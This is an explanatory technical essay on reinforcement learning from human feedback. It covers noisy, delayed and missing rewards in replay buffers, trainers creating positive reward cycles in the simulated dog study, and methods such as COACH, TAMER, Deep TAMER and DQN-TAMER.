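Here E is the uncertainty that more training could remove, and A is the randomness that would remain. If A is 0.51, as in the corridor, and E falls from 0.51 to 0.01 as the agent learns, the priority falls from 0.35 to 0.01, even though the labels are just as noisy. In a test with five choices that had the same average reward but different amounts of noise, prioritising by TD error oversampled the noisiest choice, and the new method didn't. The new method had a higher median score than ordinary prioritised replay on 57 Atari games, although it did worse on a few, including Breakout. It needs several value estimates to measure E, and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used ten.

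The alignment scores that Pleiss and colleagues use to choose transitions can reduce one kind of noise but miss wrong reward labels. They compare targets based on an old and a recent estimate of the next state's value, and both targets contain the same stored reward. Suppose the recent estimate is 0.2 lower than the old one. A correctly labelled step forward, with an error of 0.30 under the old estimate and 0.10 under the recent one, scores 0.33. A mislabelled step, with errors of −1.70 and −1.90, scores 1, so the program would keep the wrong label.

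### A reward logged one step late

Now suppose the person makes no mistakes, but the program stores each reward with the step after the one it was about:

| Action | Reward the person meant | Reward in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | +1 | none yet |
| Forward | +1 | +1 |
| Back | −1 | +1 |
| Forward | +1 | −1 |

A step back gets the praise for the step before it, and the next step forward gets the blame for the step back. If the agent steps forward 95% of the time, the stored reward averages 0.90 for both actions, because it depends only on the previous step. The −1 still lowers the value of the cell that the agent stepped back into, and bootstrapping can carry that lower value back to the step that caused it. But the agent usually reaches the same cell by walking forward, so the network averages the −1 with many rewards of +1. The reward for the last step out of cell 20 arrives after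 the episode has ended, so the program either loses it or assigns it to the next episode.

The underlying problem is that the cell number no longer contains everything that determines the next reward. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, describe the standard remedy, which is to add the agent's recent actions to the state. In the corridor, a delay of one step would double the number of states to 40. A delay of six steps would require 20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 states, and a delay of 24 steps would require about 336 million. (Six and 24 were the extremes for MacGlashan and colleagues' robot.)

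Lee and colleagues shrink this number by merging action histories that lead to the same current state. If every action has a predictable effect, this leaves no more states than the original task has. Their method beat strong alternatives on simulated robots, particularly with long delays. However, they assume that observations arrive as late as rewards. If a program in the corridor task receives the agent's current cell immediately, only the person's reward is late. Merging histories by current cell would then discard the record of which action the reward was for.

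When the lag is known and constant, it is simpler to add each transition to the buffer only after its reward arrives. Errors that do get in stay for a long time. A buffer of a million transitions covers 50,000 straight walks through the corridor. If an engineer fixes the faulty logging, half of the buffer will still contain shifted rewards 500,000 steps later. Storing the time of every action and button press would let the engineer repair the old entries too.

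### One reward at the end

"Delayed" can also mean that the agent gets a single total at the end of an episode, as in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), which tries to turn that total into a reward for each step. Suppose the person in the corridor gives +1 only when the agent leaves cell 20. An agent that moves at random takes 420 steps on average to do so, so only about one transition in 420 has a reward.

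If the values are stored in a table that starts at zero, and one-step targets come from a frozen copy of it, the reward's effect moves back one cell per copy, as in the five-cell column. Cell 1's value therefore stays at zero until after the 19th copy. With 10,000 updates between copies, that takes 190,000 updates, and learning the value takes some of the next 10,000. At four actions per update, the first 190,000 updates take 760,000 actions, or 38,000 straight walks.

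With three-step returns, the network can learn values for cells 18, 19 and 20 before the first copy, and each copy extends the range by three cells. It can then start learning cell 1's value after six copies, or 60,000 updates. The early values are too low, though, because after a random step forward from cell 18, the agent takes the next two steps forward only a quarter of the time. That cell's value therefore starts near 0.25 instead of 0.98. The targets are also noisier. If the person judged every step and 15% of the judgments were flipped, the variance of the rewards in each target would rise from 0.51 to 1.50.

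*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) makes the same argument for multi-step updates with target networks. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 20-step methods at copy intervals of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and the methods that relied more on bootstrapping seemed more sensitive to the interval. In the corridor, a full 20-step return would carry the reward back to cell 1 without any copy.

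Copying more often also speeds things up. With 100 updates between copies, cell 1 would wait for only 1,900 updates. But the program would draw the rewarded transition only about eight times between copies, compared with about 760 times at the longer interval, so each copy would contain a rougher estimate. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, express this trade-off for tables as

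new error ≤ γ · old error + error from the unfinished fit

where both sides are averages over chance. While the values are far off, a rough fit is good enough. Later, the program needs longer intervals to average out the noise. Weissmann and colleagues prove that a fixed interval is less efficient than one that grows at a suitable rate. At γ = 0.99, their rate makes each interval about 0.7% longer than the last, so it doubles roughly every 100 copies. This seems well suited to human rewards, since short intervals would carry sparse praise back quickly and longer ones would average out the flips.

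A neural network can move value back faster than one cell per copy because the cells share weights, but this doesn't always help the agent. If an update for cell 20 raises the values of both actions in cell 19 equally, it doesn't help the agent choose between them. In Panahi and colleagues' corridor, using a simplified form of prioritised replay with a network made the value errors rise sharply early in training, possibly because the replay oversampled the final step and the network spread the high value too far. Copying the weights only every 500 updates reduced this rise and made the pattern of values much like a table's, but it also slowed the reward's movement back along the corridor. The count of one cell per copy is therefore most accurate when the network treats the cells as distinct.

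### No feedback and a reward of zero

Suppose the person judges steps again but doesn't respond to every one. In cell 10, the correct value of a step forward is 10.5, and the next cell is worth 9.6. If the person says nothing and the program stores 0, the target is 0.99 × 9.6 ≈ 9.5. The TD error is −1, so the update lowers the estimated value of a correct action.

If silence is equally likely after every step, storing it as 0 only rescales the rewards, as even flips do. A person who answers 20% of the time gives 0.20 on average for a step forward and −0.20 for a step back. But if the person praises half of the steps forward and criticises only a fifth of the steps back, the averages are 0.50 and −0.20. A step forward and a step back then earn 0.30 together, so the agent again does best by pacing back and forth and never leaving, even though every answer was correct. People often praise more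 than they punish, so this is a realistic danger.

The program could instead leave unanswered steps out of training. The remaining rewards would have the right averages, but the agent would learn nothing about actions that nobody judged, and the skewed mix of training data could cause divergence, as in the two-state example. A reward model could predict the missing rewards, though its predictions would also contain errors. With any of these options, the buffer should record "no answer" separately from 0, because the program can't tell them apart later.

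### Old rewards after the person's standard changes

Finally, suppose the person decides that the agent should stay near the start, and from then on gives −1 for a step forward and +1 for a step back. The buffer holds a million transitions with the old rewards. After n new steps, if the proportion of steps forward stays the same, the average stored reward for a step forward is

1 − 2n / 1,000,000

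Each action's average reward in the buffer reaches zero only after 500,000 steps. A person judging one step per second would need about 139 hours to provide that many rewards, even with no mistakes. With a buffer of 1,000 transitions, it would take 500 steps, or a little over eight minutes, but the agent would lose most of the variety that replay provides. The conflicting rewards affect the update in the same way as flipped rewards, because halfway through the change both actions' rewards have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

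*RLNVR* (2025) points out that most methods for noisy rewards assume errors that average zero or stay within known limits, whereas real feedback is often biased and changes over time. Wang and colleagues did change the flip rates in a small task, three times over 70,000 steps. Their program estimated the rates from recent rewards only and adjusted after each change. The true reward stayed the same, so the test shows that a program can follow a person whose accuracy varies, but not whether it can follow one who wants something new.

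If a reward model supplies the rewards, the program can retrain the model on recent judgments and recompute every reward in the buffer. Without a reward model, the program can record when the person gave each reward and sample recent transitions more often, or delete old transitions when the person announces a change.

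## People training a simulated dog

In the corridor, pacing back and forth produced a net reward because the person made lopsided mistakes or left some steps unjudged. People can create the same kind of positive cycle even when they judge every step exactly as they intend. Ho, Littman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) by asking people to train an animated dog.

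### A path, a garden and a house

The dog walks on a grid of nine tiles:

```
path     path     house
path     garden   garden
start    garden   garden
```

The dog should go up twice and then right twice, staying out of the garden. After each step, the trainer moves a slider between −1 ("a mild but uncomfortable shock") and +1 ("a few delicious treats"). Scolding is at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5.

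Ho and colleagues wanted to know how people expect the dog to use this feedback. People might expect the dog to collect feedback like food. It would then add up all the feedback it expects to receive from now on, as a Q-learner does, so a good trainer would have to make sure that the desired route has the largest total. Or people might expect the dog to treat feedback as a comment on the step it just took. Praise would then mean "that was right", and the dog would have no reason to go back and earn the same praise again.

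*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the work, uses probabilities to describe the dog that treats feedback as comments. The dog considers every policy the trainer might have in mind and favours those that make the feedback so far likely. Suppose a tile has two exits, only one of which is right, and the dog assumes that trainers praise 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. If the dog is praised for taking one exit, the odds that this exit is right rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and a second praise for the same step raises them to 81:1. More praise would make the dog surer, but it has no value to the dog as a reward.

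Both kinds of dog would learn the same thing if the task were a single choice, but they differ when the dog can return to a tile. The researchers therefore looked for positive cycles, which are loops of steps that give the dog more reward than punishment in total. Someone who expects the dog to collect rewards should avoid creating these loops, while someone who is only commenting on steps has no reason to avoid them.

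In the first experiment, 39 online workers judged 24 single steps, which covered every possible move on the grid. A different dog made each step, so nobody was reacting to a dog's earlier behaviour. Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback around a loop (up, up, right, down, down, left). The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. The dog lost less on the two steps into and through the garden than it earned on the other four. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so the trainers can't have assumed that a dog would find the loop unappealing.

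The average feedback over all 24 steps was −0.03, so people punished about as much as they praised, and general kindness doesn't explain the result. The loop gives a net positive reward because people also praised the step out of the garden and then every correct step along the path, however the dog had got there.

Two styles of feedback were about equally common. Some people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Others rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which lets a dog earn praise by walking back and forth between two tiles. Most of the second group had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so they probably hadn't misunderstood the task. Only one person's feedback would have suited a dog that tries to collect rewards.

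Most people still gave the loop a positive total after getting to know a particular dog. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The researchers had fixed its steps in advance so that it wandered at random for two days, then improved, and was perfect on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the loop. The total averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. People had praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but they had continued to praise them.

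The 2019 article extends the perfect stretch to seven days. After that, the loop averaged +0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so its true value may be zero. Given enough time, people come close to removing this loop. However, they still praised the correct steps, and the researchers didn't test other loops on that day. A Q-learner trained on the earlier feedback could have learned to circle long before then.

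Ho and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with only physical feedback (from a shock to a biscuit) or only spoken feedback (from a harsh scolding to strong praise). The feedback contained at least one positive cycle for 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the spoken one. In a third set of experiments, people trained algorithms that responded to their feedback. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people have a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. These repetitions come from the same group of researchers and mostly the same pool of online workers, so they provide little evidence about professional animal trainers or people who have weeks to learn how a system responds.

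Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) also argue, in *Social is special*, that learners *should* treat feedback this way. In their example, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. A learner that only sought praise would have no reason to keep writing clearly once the praise stopped. Research on punishment between people is consistent with this argument. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people expect a punishment's effect on later behaviour to depend on what kind of punishment the recipient *believes* it was, even when that belief is wrong.

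### A loop worth more than the house

The average loop takes six steps and earns 1.20, or 0.20 per step. At γ = 0.99, repeating it for ever is worth about

0.20 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

Walking to the house takes four steps, so the return would be only 3.9 even if each step earned the maximum reward of 1. The correct Q-values for this feedback therefore favour circling through the garden, and a Q-learner that makes no errors learns the wrong behaviour. More ratings, a target network or Double DQN would only bring its estimates closer to those values. Ho and colleagues calculated the best policy for each person's feedback at γ = 0.99, and for 38 of the 39 people it led into a loop with positive total reward.

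The result depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each step into the garden and 1 for entering the house. A dog on the tile beside the house can go in or take a shorter loop back to the same tile (down, left, up, right), which earns −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

| γ | Value of entering the house | Value of repeating the short loop for ever |
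|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two options are equally good at a γ of about 0.83. Below that value, the dog goes into the house, because the scolding comes first and the later praise no longer makes up for it.

Most earlier systems that learned from human reward used low discount factors. Knox and Stone seem to have been the first to notice this pattern, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). The cake experiment used 0.75, and most of the others used 0.7 to 0.9. Knox and Stone's own system, *TAMER*, used 0, so it simply picked the action it predicted the person would like best. One system for controlling a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

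Knox and Stone called the underlying difficulty the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to people's preference for praise. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. Eight of them were training Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game. A surplus of praise makes positive cycles more likely, but the dog experiment shows these cycles can arise without it.

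To test the effect of the discount factor γ, Knox and Stone used models of the rewards that 19 people had given in mountain car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on each model at many values of γ. For all 19 models, the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit when γ was 1, and the same happened for 18 models when γ was 0.99. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

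The 19 people had trained an agent with γ = 0, however, and might have behaved differently with one that looked further ahead. So Knox and Stone also had 42 people train a simulated robot live, in a maze of 30 cells where the shortest route takes 19 steps. Each robot used one of five values of the discount factor γ and planned almost perfectly for the rewards it had received. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but each group had only about ten people, too few to detect a difference between 0 and 0.7.

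Some trainers did adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person training at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. This often wasn't enough. The rewards of 35 of the 42 people contained at least one positive cycle, including those of half the people who mostly punished. (A follow-up paper from 2013 gives the share with a positive cycle as 66.7% instead of 83.3%. That is probably a slip, since 66.7% is the share of people who mostly praised.)

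A low γ avoids the problem but makes the agent short-sighted. If the person in the 20-cell corridor gave a reward only at the exit, then at γ = 0.75 that reward would count for only 0.4% of its full value in cell 1, and almost any noise would hide it. The person therefore has to reward the right move in every cell, and the agent never learns the purpose of those moves.

### Turning the end into a new start

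Reaching the house is unattractive partly because the feedback stops there. In 2013, Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* removed this disadvantage by making the task continuing, so that a robot that reaches the goal goes back to the start and keeps receiving rewards. In a DQN, this would mean ignoring the end-of-episode flag and storing the start as the next state.

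The change would also work for the dog in the table above. In four steps, a trip to the house now earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the short loop earns 1.0, so going to the house is better. Adding the same amount to every reward no longer affects which policy is best, because no policy can earn more by making the task last longer. But the trainer still has to reward progress more than pacing. If someone gives 0.5 for every step onto the path and 0.5 for entering the house, pacing is as good as going to the house.

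With live trainers in the 30-cell maze, the continuing version was about equally successful at every discount factor below 1, though 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) then examined what the successful robots had learned. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 could reach the goal from all ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The main reason to want a high discount factor with human reward is that the agent can learn the goal as well as the route.

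The robot in this test updated the values of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which isn't possible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that mostly updates states near the robot's current position. The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, and far fewer robots went on to reach it ten times. They argue that because all values start at zero and most rewards are positive, updated cells look better than the others. The robot therefore stays among familiar cells, which get still more updates, and the person never gets to reward anything near the goal.

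Knox and Stone list Q-learning among the methods with this local bias. A DQN probably has it too, since its replay buffer contains only states the agent has already visited. Its shared weights may still carry some value over to new states. Starting with high values everywhere would push the agent to explore, but it would then spend a long time ignoring the person's latest feedback.

Failure can look harmless if it doesn't end the episode, as with the missed ball in Breakout, so in a continuing task the person has to punish it explicitly. When Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, the near-perfect planner still did best in the continuing version. In the episodic version, it did worse than the planner with uneven updates, probably because it was better at finding the positive cycles in a flawed reward.

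### Praise for getting better

Both remedies still use the feedback as a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues instead based a method on their idea that feedback indicates an action's advantage over the learner's current behaviour.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1, so the trainer praises it. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the trainer scolds the learner for taking it. The trainer can therefore lead the learner towards the best action in stages without changing the goal.

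The method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no Q-values. It keeps a policy π that gives each action a probability, and after feedback f it changes the policy's weights by

θ ← θ + η · f · ∇log π(a|s)

Praise moves the weights along the gradient, which makes the action more probable. Punishment moves them the opposite way, and silence leaves them unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising a well-learned action without weakening it. COACH also never adds up future feedback, so the dog doesn't learn to favor a loop of actions just because it would keep earning praise.

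MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one case the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. TAMER failed to learn from this kind of training and tended to forget earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both methods worked, so the results don't show how well most people would do with COACH.

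The advantage interpretation doesn't explain the dog's loop, though. An exact advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the task's own reward and chance plays no part. Around a loop, with γ close to 1, each tile's value is added once and subtracted once, so the values cancel. Only the task's own reward remains, and a loop that achieves nothing has none. If people measured every step against the same fixed policy, they would take back as much for lost progress as they gave for gaining it. The average of +1.20 suggests that they don't, perhaps because they mark steps as right or wrong without judging how much each one gains or loses.

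COACH needs only the direction of the feedback to be right, so it can tolerate this. But the person has to do all the looking ahead. COACH learns a policy rather than a goal, so it would probably handle a blocked route no better than the short-sighted robots did. Using it also means giving up Q-learning.

### Old praise in the replay buffer

Feedback that depends on the learner's behaviour goes out of date as the learner improves. In the example with three actions, a replay buffer might hold many early rewards of +1 for the middle action and many later ones of −1. Their average depends mostly on how many rewards from each period are still in the buffer. The old rewards are misleading even though the person has wanted the same thing throughout, unlike in the corridor example, where the person's goal changed.

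Old feedback can also preserve a loop after the trainer has nearly removed it. Suppose the dog's loop earned +1.20 while the first half of the buffer was collected and +0.19 during the second half. The stored average is about +0.70, and repeating the loop forever at γ = 0.99 is still worth about 12.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, faced this problem when they combined COACH with a deep network and a replay buffer. Their version, Deep COACH, stores short stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with a piece of feedback. Because an older policy chose those steps, the program multiplies each step's contribution to the update by

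probability of the action now / probability of the action then

If the agent took an action with probability 0.25 when the person praised it and would now take it with probability 0.5, the importance sampling ratio is 2, so the old praise gets twice the weight. The ratio corrects for how often the current policy would take the action, but it doesn't change the stored praise, which the person gave relative to a worse policy and might not give today. The praise therefore counts for more even though the action's advantage is probably shrinking as the action becomes normal.

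Deep COACH still worked well in short sessions. Two of the researchers trained agents in the game Minecraft, using only the image on the screen, to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. A conventional reward can go wrong on the patrol task, since an agent that earned points at each corner could stay at one corner and keep collecting them.

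The trainers' feedback on the walk to the gold block was mostly negative at first and became rarer as the agent improved, which fits the advantage interpretation. Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room after a few updates from the buffer, then usually recovered. Arumugam and colleagues describe this as minor forgetting. They didn't test whether outdated praise contributed, though feedback has little time to become outdated in a 15-minute session.

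## Maze and taxi tasks with simulated human feedback

COACH avoids positive cycles by not using Q-values. *TAMER*, an older method, learns a value for every action, but only from a person's feedback. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) combined TAMER with a DQN so that the agent could use both a person's feedback and the task's own reward. They tested it in a small maze and a taxi game, using a simple program in place of the human trainer.

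### TAMER: predicting the person's feedback

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that trainers judge an action with its consequences in mind. The feedback is then a direct label on what the agent just did, so learning from it is an ordinary prediction problem. TAMER trains a function Ĥ(s, a) to predict the feedback for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Like COACH, TAMER never adds up future feedback, so it doesn't bootstrap and isn't drawn into positive cycles.

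The program updates Ĥ only when the trainer gives feedback h, changing it to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). The agent doesn't need to take random actions as long as the trainer knows the task. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the predicted feedback for it eventually falls below that for another action, which the agent then tries. But the agent may never try an action whose merits the trainer doesn't know about.

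In fast tasks, the program also has to work out which action the feedback was about. Knox and Stone assume a probability distribution for the trainer's delay and credit each recent step with the probability that the feedback was meant for it. In mountain car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step is too recent to get any credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program then compares the feedback with the average of its predictions for these steps, weighted by their credit.

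Agents trained this way by people learned quickly but did not reach the best final performance. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable method that learned values step by step needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that search directly for a good policy had learned nothing after 100 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In mountain car, agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes, then performed about as well.

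### Deep TAMER and its feedback buffer

The original TAMER used a linear model, which can't do much with raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and changed the loss to

w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is the probability that the feedback was about that particular step. They trained agents on Atari Bowling at about 20 steps per second and assumed a delay of anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so one key press labels about 76 steps. Most of those steps had nothing to do with the person's judgment. The method relies on irrelevant steps collecting a mixture of praise and punishment over the session, while the steps that matter collect mostly one or the other.

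Fifteen minutes of feedback is too little to train a large image-processing network, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of it beforehand. They recorded screens from random play and trained a network to compress each pair of screens into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild them. During the session with the person, the compression network stayed fixed, and the feedback trained only two small layers and the output layer.

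Deep TAMER also has a replay buffer, which stores every piece of feedback with the steps it might refer to. The program updates the network whenever new feedback arrives and also trains on samples from the buffer every ten steps. People gave feedback only about once every 25 steps, so most updates reused old feedback. Warnell and colleagues note that their buffer makes up for sparse feedback, while DQN's keeps learning stable. Deep TAMER needs less help with stability because its targets are numbers people gave, which don't change when the network does. But it never deletes old feedback, so if a trainer becomes stricter, the buffer will contain conflicting labels.

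Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and by the end it had passed the professional tester's score from the DQN experiments. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. Double DQN learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and other deep reinforcement learning methods had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

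Bowling suits this method unusually well. A game has a few important decisions, each followed by an obvious result, and people can easily judge throws they couldn't make themselves. The delay distribution also had to fit the game. When another eight people used a version designed for feedback within about a second, their agents did worse, probably because trainers waited two to four seconds to see how many pins fell.

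### DQN-TAMER's two networks

Arakawa and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope with five properties of real feedback:

- **Binary values.** The person says only "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1).
- **Delay.** The feedback arrives after a varying number of steps.
- **Stochasticity.** The person responds to some steps and not to others.
- **Unsustainability.** The person leaves before the agent has finished learning.
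- **Natural reactions.** The program may have to read feedback from a face, and it will sometimes get it wrong.

Their agent has two separate networks. Q learns from the task's reward exactly as in a DQN, and H learns from the feedback as in Deep TAMER. The program combines them only when it chooses an action:

action = the a with the largest α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and the program multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step. The human term's weight therefore halves about every 6,900 steps and eventually becomes negligible, which leaves an ordinary DQN.

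For example, suppose that early in training Q has learned nothing and gives two moves 0.02 and 0.01, while H gives them −0.5 and 0.6. The agent takes the second move because its sum, 0.61, is larger than the first move's −0.48. If that is a mistake, the DQN can still learn that it is, because the person's feedback never enters its targets. Feedback affects Q only by influencing which transitions the agent collects.

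### The maze, the taxi and the simulated trainer

The maze has 8 × 8 cells, and the agent starts five steps from the goal. The reward is −0.01 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. The agent observes its coordinates in one version and only the eight cells around it in a harder one. In the taxi task, the agent has to pick up a passenger at one of four places on a 5 × 5 grid and drop them off at another. The reward is −1 for each step, 20 for a correct drop-off, and −10 for a wrong pickup or drop-off.

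The simulated trainer gives +1 if a step brings the agent closer to the goal, counted in rows plus columns, and −1 otherwise. (In the taxi task, the goal is the passenger until the agent has picked them up.) The feedback arrives at once with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. Arakawa and colleagues assumed that a real system wouldn't know these probabilities, so H treats all three delays as equally likely. They also varied how often the trainer responds, and in some experiments it left after 30 episodes. They compared four agents, each averaged over 30 runs:

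| Agent | Learns from the task's reward | Learns from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Yes | No |
| DQN with reward shaping | Yes | Yes, added to the reward |
| Deep TAMER | No | Yes, through H |
| DQN-TAMER | Yes | Yes, through H |

Adding the feedback to the reward helped the DQN in the maze when the feedback was immediate, but with delayed feedback the agent did about as well as a DQN with none. The paper's warning elsewhere that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful goes further than this comparison supports. Less frequent feedback hurt every agent that used it, Deep TAMER most of all. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from. DQN-TAMER kept improving by learning from the task's reward, and it did best in both tasks.

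### Why delay hurt one agent more than the other

A natural explanation is that H allows for delay and the shaped reward doesn't. But the delay probabilities suggest that this can't be the main reason. They determine how much of the credit reaches the right step under different rules:

| What the program does with a piece of feedback | Credit that reaches the right step |
|---|---|
| Gives it all to the current step | 30% |
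| Spreads it evenly over the last three steps | 33% |
| Spreads it by the true probabilities | 46% |
| Gives it all to the previous step | 60% |

The shaped DQN follows the first rule and H follows the second, so H's labels are hardly any cleaner.

How each agent uses the labels matters more. Suppose the agent steps closer to the goal 90% of the time, the trainer judges every step, and neighbouring steps are independent. If feedback is taken at face value, a step closer gets 0.86 on average, and a step away gets 0.26, because most of its feedback was meant for the good steps around it. Spreading the feedback evenly gives 0.87 and 0.20. In both cases the better step has the higher label, which is enough for H. A Q-learner also adds up future rewards, and a step away and a step back earn 1.12 together, more than the reward for reaching the goal. The praise would stop once the agent stepped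 back and forth often enough, but the old rewards would stay in its buffer.

This explanation is untested, because the two agents differed both in how they handled delay and in where the feedback went. A DQN with its shaped reward moved back by one step would have been a useful fifth agent. It would have put 60% of the feedback on the right step, almost twice as much as H did.

### How far the results apply to real people

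Unlike a person, the simulated trainer judges every step by the same rule, whatever the agent did before, and doesn't become stricter or give feedback less often over time. Its penalty for a step away equals its reward for a step closer, so apart from the delay it can't create the positive cycles that people created for the dog. That makes the test too easy, particularly for the shaped DQN. But the rule ignores walls, so it punishes the first step of a necessary detour, which a sensible person wouldn't do.

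Real people also differ from one another more than a fixed response rate suggests. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual reality experiment, 4 of 48 participants gave no feedback in sessions of up to 15 minutes.

The tasks are also tiny. An 8 × 8 maze has at most 64 positions, so an agent that knows its coordinates could use a table. It is also easier to choose how fast the human term should fade in a small task. If every episode lasted the full 1,000 steps, α_h would have fallen to 0.05 when the trainer left after 30 episodes. With 20-step episodes, it would still be 0.94, and the agent would keep following H for a long time.

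Arakawa and colleagues included a real person in one demonstration, in which a small wheeled robot learned to get through a physical maze while a camera filmed the person's face. A classifier turned a happy expression into +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness into −1. The robot learned even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. But they report no comparison with a robot that ignored the face. Since DQN-TAMER also learns from the task's reward, the robot might have learned the maze without human feedback, so the demonstration doesn't show how much error the method can tolerate.

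### Eight ways to combine feedback with a task reward

An earlier experiment gives better evidence for the action rule. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used two models of feedback that real trainers had given in mountain car, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. They combined each model with SARSA in eight ways. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. They ran each combination at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run.

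| How the program uses the prediction Ĥ | Effect on total reward, compared with SARSA alone |
|---|---|
| Adds it to Q only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best with both trainers |
| Lets Ĥ choose the action outright, less and less often | Second best |
| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Adds it to Q permanently, in updates as well | Better |
| Uses it as the starting values for Q | Not consistently better |
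| Adds a reward for moving to states where Ĥ is higher | Little effect |
| Offers Ĥ's favourite as an extra action | Better with the best trainer, worse with the typical one |
| Gives it to the network as an extra input | Worse |

These results are for the more favourable of two sets of starting values. The best method was essentially DQN-TAMER's rule, except that the weight decreased by 2% per episode instead of 0.01% per step. Most of the successful methods influenced the agent's behaviour, then gradually reduced that influence. Almost all of them performed better after 500 episodes than SARSA alone did after 1,000.

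Rewarding movement between states helped little, even though it is the safe kind of reward shaping in theory. The extra reward is the difference between two states' scores, so it cancels around any loop, as the values in an exact advantage do. Knox and Stone suggest the reason is that people's feedback mainly reflects which action is better in a given state, and hardly reflects which states are better.

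The starting Q-values also affected the results. Every step in mountain car gives a reward of −1, so a starting value of 0 is far too high, and trying an action lowers its value. If the human term steers the agent towards good actions, those actions soon look worse than the ones it hasn't tried. The combinations worked better when all values started at about −120. A network that starts near zero could have the same problem in the taxi task, where every step also gives a reward of −1.

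This was one task with a linear model, and Knox and Stone reported each method at its best setting. A recent experiment with a very different signal had partly similar results. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings of blood flow in the brains of 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm. A classifier predicted from each recording whether the robot's action was good. Adding this prediction to the Q-value targets helped the robot most, using it to set replay priorities helped a little, and adding it to the reward did almost nothing. However, the researchers trained the classifier on how good the actions really were, so its predictions may not reflect what the people thought of them.

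### Real trainers since 2024

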